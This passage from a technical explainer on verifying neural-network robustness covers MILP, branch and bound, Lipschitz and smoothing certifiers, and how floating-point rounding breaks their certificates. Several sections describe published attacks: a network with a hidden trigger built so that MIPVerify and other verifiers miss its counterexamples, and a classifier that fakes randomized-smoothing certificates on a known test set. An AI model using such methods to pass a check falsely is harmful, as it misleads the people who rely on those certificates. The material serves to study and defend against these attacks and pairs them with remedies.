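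A verifier can avoid this loss by treating each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. Tjeng and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input a between l and u and output h, a variable d that is either 0 or 1 selects the case:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ a − l(1 − d).

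These constraints force h = a when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The l-infinity ball adds two linear constraints per input, and a solver then minimises the margin. Because the encoding is exact, the solver returns the true minimum and an input that attains it. At (1, 0) with ε = 0.6, the minimum is −0.2, attained at (1, −0.6), the counterexample from the previous section.

For the centre (0.3, 0) with ε = 0.45, two binary variables give four cases, few enough to solve by hand:

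| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Margin | Smallest value in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| not negative | not negative | 2x₂ + 1 | 0.1 |
| not positive | not negative | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.1 |
| not negative | not positive | x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 1 |
| not positive | not positive | 1 | 1 |

Every entry in the last column is positive, which proves robustness where the relaxation failed.

A network with 1,000 undecided units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, too many to enumerate. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball needs no binary variable, so Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick-to-compute bounds on the units' inputs, which removes many of these variables.

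Branch and bound applies the same idea more gradually. It first tries a fast relaxation on the whole ball. If that fails, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. In the example, one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough. Where x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second hidden unit is 0 and the margin is at least 1. Otherwise, that unit equals x₁ − x₂, and the lower line for the first unit gives a margin of at least 2x₂ + 1, which is at least 0.1. The verifier solves two easy problems instead of four cases, without splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂. The method is complete for ReLU networks because splitting every undecided unit eventually leaves only linear problems.

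### The Lipschitz check

The last method computes one number for the whole network in advance. Suppose that the margin between two classes never changes by more than L per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. Then within ε of x it cannot fall by more than Lε, and the input is robust if

margin at x > L·ε

for every competing class. The proof is one line long, and checking an input takes one run of the network, a multiplication and a comparison.

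Brau and colleagues find L by multiplying the constants of the layers. For the l2 norm, the constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. The first layer of the example network has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and stretches every vector by √2. Subtracting the second hidden unit from the first can contribute another factor of √2, so L = 2. The margin at (1, 0) is 1, and 1 > 2ε certifies every l2 distance below 0.5. Adding separate constants for the two scores gives 2√2 instead, which accounts for the 0.35 in the previous section. For the l-infinity norm, the same product is 4, which certifies distances up to 0.25, as intervals did.

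The product is exact here because both steps reach their worst case on the same input change. This rarely happens in larger networks, and Brau and colleagues describe the product as typically far too pessimistic for networks trained without regard to it. The constant also does not depend on where the input lies. At (−1, 0), both hidden units are 0 and stay at 0 nearby. The nearest tie is at (0, −1), about 1.41 away, but because the margin is 1, the check still proves robustness only up to a radius of 0.5.

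The usual remedy is to train networks with a known, small Lipschitz constant and large margins. Murray reports that checks of this kind take milliseconds per input and that recent work applies them to models with billions of parameters. Algorithms can only approximate spectral norms, and the direction of the error matters. Power iteration, a common technique, approaches the norm from below, which could make L too small and the certificate false. Gram iteration approaches it from above, so the only harm is that some robust inputs go uncertified.

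### How hard the problem is

The general problem, as Alsmann and colleagues state it, is to decide whether a ReLU network with rational weights has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and whose output satisfies another. Searching for a counterexample in an l-infinity ball is a case of this problem, where the first set defines the ball and the second requires class j to score at least as high as class c. The problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017 in work on their verifier Reluplex, and Sälzer and Lange gave the full proof in 2021.

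The problem is in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, given one bit for each ReLU that records whether it is on or off. Fixing these bits makes the network linear, so the question becomes a linear program over rational numbers, which can be solved in polynomial time.

The hardness half of the proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. In the 3SAT problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Represent true as 1, false as 0 and "not r" as 1 − r. The expression

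1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. With n clauses, the sum of these expressions minus (n − 1) is 1 when every clause holds and at most 0 otherwise. Call it y₁.

Inputs such as 0.5 are neither true nor false, so the network needs a penalty for them. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these terms over all variables. The classifier gives class A a constant score of 0.5 and class B the score y₁ − n·y₂. The penalty outweighs any gain from fractional inputs, so the classifier can choose B only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. The l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5 is exactly the set of inputs between 0 and 1. The classifier is therefore locally robust at that point if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method that settled robustness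 for every network would also solve 3SAT quickly, and no fast method for 3SAT is known.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many instances are manageable. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 2026 tools solved all of them. Complexity is a separate question for networks that compute with fixed-width numbers, and the answer depends on the language in which the property is written.

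### What current tools can verify

The strongest general-purpose tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it solved 2,575 problems in the regular track, proving 1,493 properties and finding 1,082 counterexamples. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

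The 2026 entrants included SuperSimple, a minimal baseline that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties, so most of the properties the winner proved needed more than a single pass of linear bounds.

The overall figure mixes image classifiers with aircraft controllers, database indexes and other networks. On individual image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 were these:

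| Networks | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Convolutional networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

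A network's size alone does not predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and the tool proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters and an ε of only 1/255, yet the tool left more than a third of their problems unresolved. The counts for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks understate how well the tool does on ordinary test images, because the benchmarks' designers removed the images that simpler bounds could already prove robust.

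Evaluating complete test sets gives a fairer picture. In the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems from six networks, and it timed out on 2,994 of them (5%). The largest unresolved share was 14.33%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. That network had an accuracy of 85.37% and a verified robust accuracy of 60.28%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%. For a similar network trained at 8/255, the tool left only 1.32% unresolved, but verified robust accuracy was 34.60%.

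Competition results are better evidence of speed than of soundness, because the correct answer is usually unknown. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, or the proof is counted as correct. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had mostly filtered out images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. On two other benchmarks, the organisers marked a total of ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. To expose such errors, the α,β-CROWN team has contributed a benchmark in which some problems have deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

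Rounding affects counterexamples too. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting violations to within 10⁻⁶. The top four places stayed the same, but fifth and sixth place changed. With the tolerance, the number of answers marked wrong rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, because accepting a new counterexample means marking every proof of the same property wrong.

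The 2026 rules require each counterexample to be run on an ordinary processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the outputs violate it only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalized.

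Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. Many verifiers reason about the network over the real numbers, while the referee executes it. A verifier can therefore, in principle, lose 150 points for a correct proof if a counterexample exists only in the executed network.

### Why verifiers use real numbers

The property is easier to prove over the real numbers than over machine numbers. Over the reals, a ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, so a verifier can check infinitely many inputs by examining the edges and corners of each piece. Linear programming depends on this. A linear program can be solved in polynomial time if its variables may take any rational value, but it is NP-hard in general if they must lie on a grid, as machine numbers do.

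Proofs over the real numbers can also use ordinary algebra. The tight bound in the example came from simplifying (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) to 2x₂. This simplification can fail when results are rounded. In the three-digit toy format from the first section, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0.5, the sum rounds to 4 and the difference is exactly 3.5, so subtracting them gives 0.5, whereas 2x₂ is 1.

The Lipschitz theorem fails for a similar reason. Murray points out that a network stops being Lipschitz once it runs in floating point. However close two inputs are, rounding can push their outputs a fixed distance apart, so no finite L bounds the ratio of output change to input change.

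A result about the real-number network also depends only on the weights, not on the machine. Proving the property for an executed network requires a description of the execution environment, which may be complicated or undocumented, or may change between runs.

### From the proof to the running program

A user who relies on a certificate usually wants to know about the program, and the argument that leads there has three premises:

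1. If the computed bound on every margin is positive, the real-number network gives one label to the whole ball.
2. The verifier computed that bound without error.
3. The running program computes the real-number network.

Together, the three premises imply that the program gives the same label to every input in the ball that the program can accept. The first premise is a theorem, and it holds for the methods above. The other two are claims about particular pieces of software, and rounding affects only these two.

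Premise 2 fails if rounding in the verifier makes a bound too tight. The Lipschitz constant of the example network is √2 × √2 = 2, but the same product in float32 is 2 − 2⁻²³. The check 1 > L·ε then passes at ε = 0.5, even though the scores are tied on the edge of the ball. The premise is stronger than it needs to be, since an error that only loosens a bound does no harm. A verifier can keep its proofs valid by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

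Premise 3 is false as stated for almost every deployed network, because the program rounds and the real-number network does not. The conclusion can still hold if the rounding errors in the scores are too small to turn any positive margin in the ball negative. At ε = 0.4 the example network has a margin of at least 0.2 everywhere in the ball, far larger than the float32 rounding error in so small a calculation. At ε = 0.4999999 the smallest margin is only 0.0000002, but a proof over the real numbers applies equally to both cases.

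The certifier of Tobler and colleagues computes in exact rational arithmetic and comes with a machine-checked proof, so rounding cannot make premise 2 false. However, they note that its certificates are guaranteed only for a network that executes in real arithmetic.

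## Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic

Most verifiers compute their bounds in floating point, so rounding can break premise 2 and produce a certificate that is false for the real-number network. That certificate would be false even if the deployed network never rounded.

Such errors are easy to miss because, as *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) notes, standard benchmarks have no known correct answers. Researchers have therefore looked for false certificates by searching just inside certified radii and by designing networks that magnify the verifier's rounding errors.

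### Radii that round upwards

The simplest certifier is a formula. A linear classifier with two classes computes one score, w·x + b, and its sign decides the label. Over the real numbers, the robustness radius in the l2 norm is exactly

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

For w = (1, 2), b = 0 and x = (1, 0), the score is 1 and ‖w‖₂ is √5, about 2.236, so R is about 0.447. In the three-digit toy format, √5 rounds to 2 and the computed radius is 0.5. The input (0.8, −0.42) lies about 0.465 from x, inside the computed radius, but its score is −0.04, so the classifier gives it the other label.

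The same thing happens in float32 and float64 on a smaller scale. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, built an attack that exploits it. The attack moves from x towards the decision boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring perturbations that differ only in their last digits to find one that changes the label without exceeding the radius.

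Measuring the length of a perturbation also involves rounding, so two tests were used to check that the length is within the radius. The weak test uses the length computed by ordinary floating-point software. The strong test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to be within the radius. Only the weak test was applied to networks.

| Classifier | Certifier | Success, weak test | Success, strong test |
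|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | Formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, weights forced positive | Mixed-integer solver | 60.76% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, ordinary training | Mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |

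Every figure should be zero. The rate for random linear classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding is about as likely to lower a radius as to raise it. Jin and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the true radius with interval arithmetic. The computed radius was too large in about half of the trials, typically by around 10⁻¹⁵.

The results for networks are less informative about the verifier. The attack moved each image in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the label changed, and the verifier then tried to certify robustness over the distance covered. If it succeeded, the certificate was false for the executed network. However, the error could come from the verifier's bound, the network's scores or the measured distance, and the experiment does not separate them.

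Most of these violations are too small to matter to a user. For one MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the counterexample lay at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. But Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety allowance from every radius is not enough, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. For a linear classifier with inputs of 3.3 × 10⁹, it reached the order of 1,000. A sound allowance has to come from a bound on the errors in the particular calculation.

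### A network designed around the solver's rounding

A malicious developer can make the verifier's answer depend on rounding error. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which is complete over the real numbers. MIPVerify passes its optimisation problem to a general-purpose solver that computes in float64. In float64, evaluating 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴. Evaluating 2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

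Zombori and colleagues designed a small network whose label depends on a sum of this kind over half of its input range. The network adds the terms in an order that preserves the small one, so its label agrees with that of the real-number network, but the solver loses the small term. Users have little control over the order of operations inside a commercial solver, because it depends on heuristics that the solver's makers usually keep secret.

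MIPVerify checked 8,500 variants of the network for counterexamples anywhere in the valid input range. Every variant had one, but MIPVerify reported that none did, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. It also gave the wrong answer in nearly every case for a version disguised to look more like an ordinary network.

Next they hid the same mechanism in the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had found counterexamples on 4.38% of test images. A change of at most 0.05 in the input now switches the predicted digit, so every test image that the original network labelled correctly has a counterexample inside the ball of radius 0.1, and the true robust accuracy is zero. MIPVerify still reported counterexamples for only 4.38% of images.

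They also ran four other verifiers, without tuning them, and describe these results as preliminary. The correct answer was "not robust" in every case.

| Verifier | Small network | MNIST network with the hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct in every setting | Could not process it |
| Neurify | Wrong at radii above about 0.85 | Called all 1,000 inputs robust |
| nnenum | Wrong after a small change to the network | Called 180 of 980 inputs robust, left 800 undecided |
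| RefinePoly | Not tested | Called 33 of 980 inputs robust, left the rest undecided |

RefinePoly, in the last row, combines DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues designed to account for floating-point rounding, with a mixed-integer solver. DeepPoly's soundness does not make RefinePoly sound if RefinePoly also accepts answers from an unsound solver.

Two standard attacks found the trigger, one on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%. After Zombori and colleagues made the trigger more complicated, both rates fell below 3%, the same as for the original network. Running an attack alongside the verifier is therefore useful but not sufficient.

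Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by a relative amount of about 10⁻⁹ as a defence. This left the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy at 98.11% and did not change its verification result for any test image. In the rigged network, the large terms no longer cancel exactly, so the label no longer depends on whether the solver loses a 1 to rounding. The trigger stopped working in about half of the perturbed networks. In one where it still worked, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. The defence takes little computation, but it comes with no proof, and they expect other numerical attacks to succeed.

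Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. The attack matters most when a developer submits a network for approval and would benefit from a false certificate.

### Lipschitz constants that come out too small

Certifiers based on Lipschitz constants can report too large a radius even without rounding error, because they rely on an estimate of the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and that estimate may be too small.

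Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches the current v. This factor can't exceed the maximum over all vectors, so the estimate is never too large and is usually too small.

Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM at each step, which squares its spectral norm. After n steps, it takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root of this n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

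For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the true value is 2. Starting power iteration from (1, 1) gives these estimates:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If the margin is 1 and this matrix is the only source of change, the true guaranteed distance is 0.5. After one step, power iteration certifies 0.511, which is too large, and Gram iteration certifies 0.492, which is valid. If power iteration starts from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 1 forever and it certifies a distance of 1. A random start makes this unlikely but cannot exclude it.

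The certifier that Leino and colleagues released uses power iteration. Besides the mishandled ties described earlier, Tobler and colleagues found two ways its code further reduces the constant.

One problem arises when the code rescales the vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary size, but a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰ ends up with length 1/11 instead of 1, which makes the estimate of the norm too small. To show the effect, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the scores unchanged. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 distance of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, they found counterexamples for 8,682 that the certifier had certified.

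The other comes from floating point. When a network's weights are close to the smallest normal float32 number, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and then certifies every input at every ε.

### Randomized smoothing and the shape of the noise

Randomized smoothing needs no bound on the network at all. It takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it. To label an input x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, runs the base classifier on many such noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input closer to x than

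σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the l2 norm, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Programs estimate it, typically from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, and use a lower bound that has at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong. Brau and colleagues list two drawbacks of the method, among others: the certificate is probabilistic, and running the network so many times takes a lot of computation, which increases with the confidence required.

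The proof works because the base classifier receives only a noisy copy of its input, and that copy could also have come from a nearby input. Its votes at x therefore limit how different its votes at a neighbour can be. The proof assumes that the noise can take any real value.

In floating point, a base classifier can use a noisy copy to infer which centre it came from. In the toy format, adding the noise value 0.75 to the centre 0 gives 0.75. No noise value gives 0.75 when added to the centre 4, because the format does not contain −3.25, and the neighbouring numbers −3 and −3.5 give 1 and 0.5. A base classifier that receives 0.75 can therefore rule out the centre 4, however likely values near 0.75 would be under real-valued noise.

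Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used rounding error to produce a false certificate with a few lines of code. Their base classifier takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original, which is always true over the real numbers. In float64, the check succeeded for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. That radius includes 0, which is only 0.82 away and which the smoothed classifier labels differently.

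Two centres are easier to tell apart when they are images, because each pixel value provides another chance to distinguish them. For most pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most 2/255 away such that adding noise to the first has at least a 1% chance of giving a number that adding noise to the second cannot produce. If half the values of a CIFAR-10 image are changed in this way, the probability that a noisy copy of the original could also be a noisy copy of the changed image falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Without assumptions about the base classifier, its votes on 100,000 noisy copies of one image then provide almost no information about its votes on noisy copies of the other.

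Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The standard procedure certified all 1,000 test images they used at an l2 distance of 3, although each has a counterexample within a distance of 1. The construction needs the test images in advance. They warn that a company could use it to fake certificates on a known test set, and compare this to the carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

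The fault here lies in the certification procedure, which adds the wrong noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier whose answers do not depend on earlier calls, including a network that rounds its own scores.

The repair removes floating-point noise. Pixel values lie on a fixed grid, so the procedure rounds each noisy value to the nearest grid point and treats this rounding as part of the base classifier. A noisy pixel then has only finitely many possible values. The program computes the probability of each one to high precision in advance, then samples from them using random 64-bit integers. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the chance that even one value is drawn incorrectly is below four in a million. In the one-number example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

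The repair adds little time if the program reuses the same noise for every image. Certification then takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82, and 8.67 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 8.65. Fresh noise for each image raises these times to 31.70 and 129 seconds. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share certified at each radius differed from the standard procedure by at most 0.4 percentage points. Ordinary trained networks apparently do not benefit from the rounding, although Voráček and Hein point out that the absence of a counterexample is not a proof. The repair is more complicated for inputs that do not lie on a grid.

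Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothing on a small MNIST network and reported success rates of up to 21.11% with 100 noisy copies per certificate. With 10,000 copies and the same noise, the rate fell to 4.79%. Taking more copies does not reduce rounding error, so sampling error probably explains many of these successes. Jin and colleagues say they did not study how their success rates relate to the certificate's permitted failure probability.

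### Rounding outwards

The most direct remedy is to keep an interval for every number the verifier computes, rounding each lower end down and each upper end up. Ordinary processors support this through the IEEE 754 rounding modes. In the toy format, √5 becomes the interval [2, 2.5] and the radius 1/√5 becomes [0.375, 0.5]. A certifier that returns the lower end, 0.375, is sound because the true radius is larger, about 0.447.

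Jin and colleagues prove that if a certification formula is correct over the real numbers and every operation in it has an outward-rounded version, the lower end of the final interval computed with those versions is a valid radius. When they applied this method to the random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack dropped to 0% in both tests. They did not apply it to the neural network verifiers.

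The extra arithmetic is modest. Adding two intervals takes two additions, and multiplying them takes at most four products, of which the program keeps the smallest and largest. The intervals widen with every operation, so some inputs very close to the limit can no longer be certified.

ReluVal applies the remedy only partially. It widens its intervals by a fixed constant and does not protect the coefficients of its linear formulas from rounding errors. It passed the tests of Zombori and colleagues, but after reading its code they think an attack designed for it would probably succeed.

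### Exact rational arithmetic

A verifier can also avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators can be arbitrarily large. Tobler and colleagues did this in their certifier, which they wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny compiles its real numbers to such fractions.

Exact fractions grow longer with repeated multiplication, and Gram iteration multiplies large matrices at every step. The certifier therefore cuts each entry off after 16 decimal places and adds a proven bound on what it discarded. Square roots are usually not fractions, so the program uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. For x = 5, starting at 5, this gives 3, then 2.333, then 2.238. The estimates approach √5 ≈ 2.236 from above, so the program can stop at any point and still have a valid upper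 bound.

The Lipschitz bounds take a long time to compute but are computed only once per network. On a laptop, this took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, about 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, where the inputs are about four times as large. After that, certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. Verified robust accuracy was 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points lower, respectively, than with the unverified certifier of Leino and colleagues. On these networks, the unverified certifier did not go badly wrong, and the verified one certified almost as many outputs.

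Tobler and colleagues' Dafny proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, and their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. They suggest replacing the fractions with sound interval arithmetic for speed. Gram iteration can also run in float64 if the program adds a bound on its own rounding error.

### Proofs that a second program checks

Rewriting a commercial solver in exact arithmetic is rarely an option. The solver can instead keep its inexact arithmetic if it also produces a proof that a much simpler program can check. It needs to do this only when it reports that no counterexample exists, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

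When a system of linear inequalities has no solution, there is always a short proof of that. In the example network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.4, both hidden units stay positive, so a counterexample would have to satisfy 2x₂ + 1 ≤ 0, and the ball requires −x₂ ≤ 0.4. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is false, so there is no counterexample. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole proof, and such a list is called a Farkas vector, after the lemma that guarantees it exists. Finding the multipliers may require a large optimisation, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions, which a program can do quickly in exact arithmetic.

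The contradiction can survive small errors in the solver's multipliers. If rounding turns the 2 into 1.99, the combination becomes 0.01x₂ + 1 ≤ 0.796. Because x₂ is at least −0.4, the left side is at least 0.996, so the inequality is still impossible.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this to the verifier Marabou. When Marabou splits a problem on the sign of a ReLU input, the proof records the split, so the proof is a tree with a Farkas vector at each leaf. For the centre (0.3, 0) with ε = 0.45, where one split was enough, the tree has two leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a further rule for bounds that the verifier derives from the activation functions, because a Farkas vector alone cannot justify them.

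In the 2022 experiments, the independent checker rejected 77 leaves because their vectors did not lead to a contradiction. Numerical errors had damaged these proofs, but Marabou's conclusions were still correct. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts.

The checker is a program too, so it can have faults. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents early work on a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the central step in Imandra, using a version of the Farkas lemma for polynomial equations, and converts Marabou's proofs into the form this version requires.

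The main drawback is that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a complete proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. The approach therefore suits problems that the verifier can settle with few splits.

### Why the problem is repairable

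Voráček and Hein say rounding is "not fundamental" for solver-based and relaxation-based verifiers, because developers can adapt them to account for it and often do. For Lipschitz networks, they expect the errors to be very small and easy to track while the network runs. The evidence supports them, since each kind of false certificate described here has a known remedy, and where researchers measured the loss in certified inputs, it was a fraction of a percentage point. The hardest case is a complete verifier built on a closed commercial solver, because its users cannot change the arithmetic and the proofs may be too large to check.

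Zombori and colleagues argue that the goal should be to model the network as it actually runs, including its number format and the order of its additions, rather than to increase precision. This is compatible with the view that the verifier's own arithmetic can be repaired, because they object to premise 3.

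## The network as executed is a different function

A verifier with perfect arithmetic still proves a statement about the real-number network. Premise 3, that the running program computes the same function, is almost never true. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, points out that one trained network can exist as a PyTorch module, an exported file and a compiler's internal code. A property can hold for one of these while the deployed system executes another. Verifiers usually read an exported file, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the common exchange formats hide most details of the final program, including its floating-point types and numerical optimisations.

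### Robustness in an execution environment

Fix an execution environment E, meaning a number format, a rounding mode, an order of operations, a library, a machine and a batch size. The executed network takes a vector x′ of numbers that the format can represent and returns a label. Some environments return different labels for the same x′ on different runs, so let F_E(x′) be the set of all labels that E can return for x′. The executed network is locally robust at x if

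for every representable x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F_E(x′) = {c},

where c is the label at the centre. The distance is exact, with no rounding. Szász and colleagues also work with sets of outputs, because a deployed network may run in an environment that is partly random. Murray limits the inputs to representable vectors, since a float32 program cannot receive any others.

Limiting the inputs makes the property easier to satisfy than the real-number version, and requiring it to hold on every possible run makes it harder. Replacing the exact function with the rounded one can make it easier or harder, as a network with a single input shows.

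### One input, one hidden unit

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and two classes:

h = ReLU(x + 2²⁴), score of A = h − 2²⁴, score of B = 0.25.

The large constant, 16,777,216, goes in at the hidden unit and comes out again in the score. For the inputs used here the ReLU changes nothing, and the margin of A over B is

((x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴) − 0.25.

Over the real numbers, the margin equals x − 0.25. The ball with centre 1.25 and ε = 0.5 runs from 0.75 to 1.75, and the smallest margin on it is 0.5, so the real-number network is locally robust. Its robustness radius is 1, because the scores tie at x = 0.25.

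In float32, neighbouring numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so x + 2²⁴ rounds to either 2²⁴ or 2²⁴ + 2 for every x in the ball. At the centre it rounds to 2²⁴ + 2, subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 2, and the margin is 1.75, so the label is A. At x = 0.75 it rounds to 2²⁴, subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0, and the margin is −0.25, so the label is B. Since 0.75 is exactly representable in float32 and lies in the ball, the certificate is false for the executed network, although the verifier made no mistake.

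The input 1 also gets label B, because 2²⁴ + 1 is halfway between two floating-point numbers and rounds to the one with the even significand, 2²⁴. The executed network therefore has a robustness radius of 0.25, a quarter of the radius in real arithmetic.

| Evaluation | Score of A at 0.75 | Score of A at 1.25 | Smallest margin in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Float32, from left to right | 0 | 2 | −0.25 |
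| Float64, from left to right | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Float32, large terms cancelled first | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Float64 has enough digits to hold 2²⁴ + x exactly for every float32 input x in the ball. Higher precision does not remove the problem, though, because the float64 program fails in the same way when 2²⁴ is replaced with 2⁵³.

The last row of the table uses the same format and the same three terms as the second, but computes x + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) instead of (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴. The grouping matters because floating-point addition, unlike real addition, is not associative. Every operation in the three floating-point rows follows the IEEE 754 standard.

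Rounding can also create robustness, so robustness over the real numbers and robustness in floating-point arithmetic are logically independent. Suppose the score of B is raised to 1.5 and the centre is 2 with ε = 0.75, so that the ball runs from 1.25 to 2.75. The real margin is x − 1.5, which is negative at 1.25, so the real-number network is not robust. In float32 the score of A is 2 for every x strictly between 1 and 3, so the margin is 0.5 throughout the ball and the program is robust. If a verifier reports 1.25 as a counterexample, the counterexample is valid for the real-number network, but the program gives 1.25 the same label as the centre.

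### Steps instead of slopes

Over the real numbers, the score of A is x. In float32 it is a step function that equals 0 from −0.5 to 1 and 2 between 1 and 3. The next float32 number after 1 is larger by 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012, and the score jumps by 2 between these two inputs. The ratio of output change to input change there is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, whereas the real-number network has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

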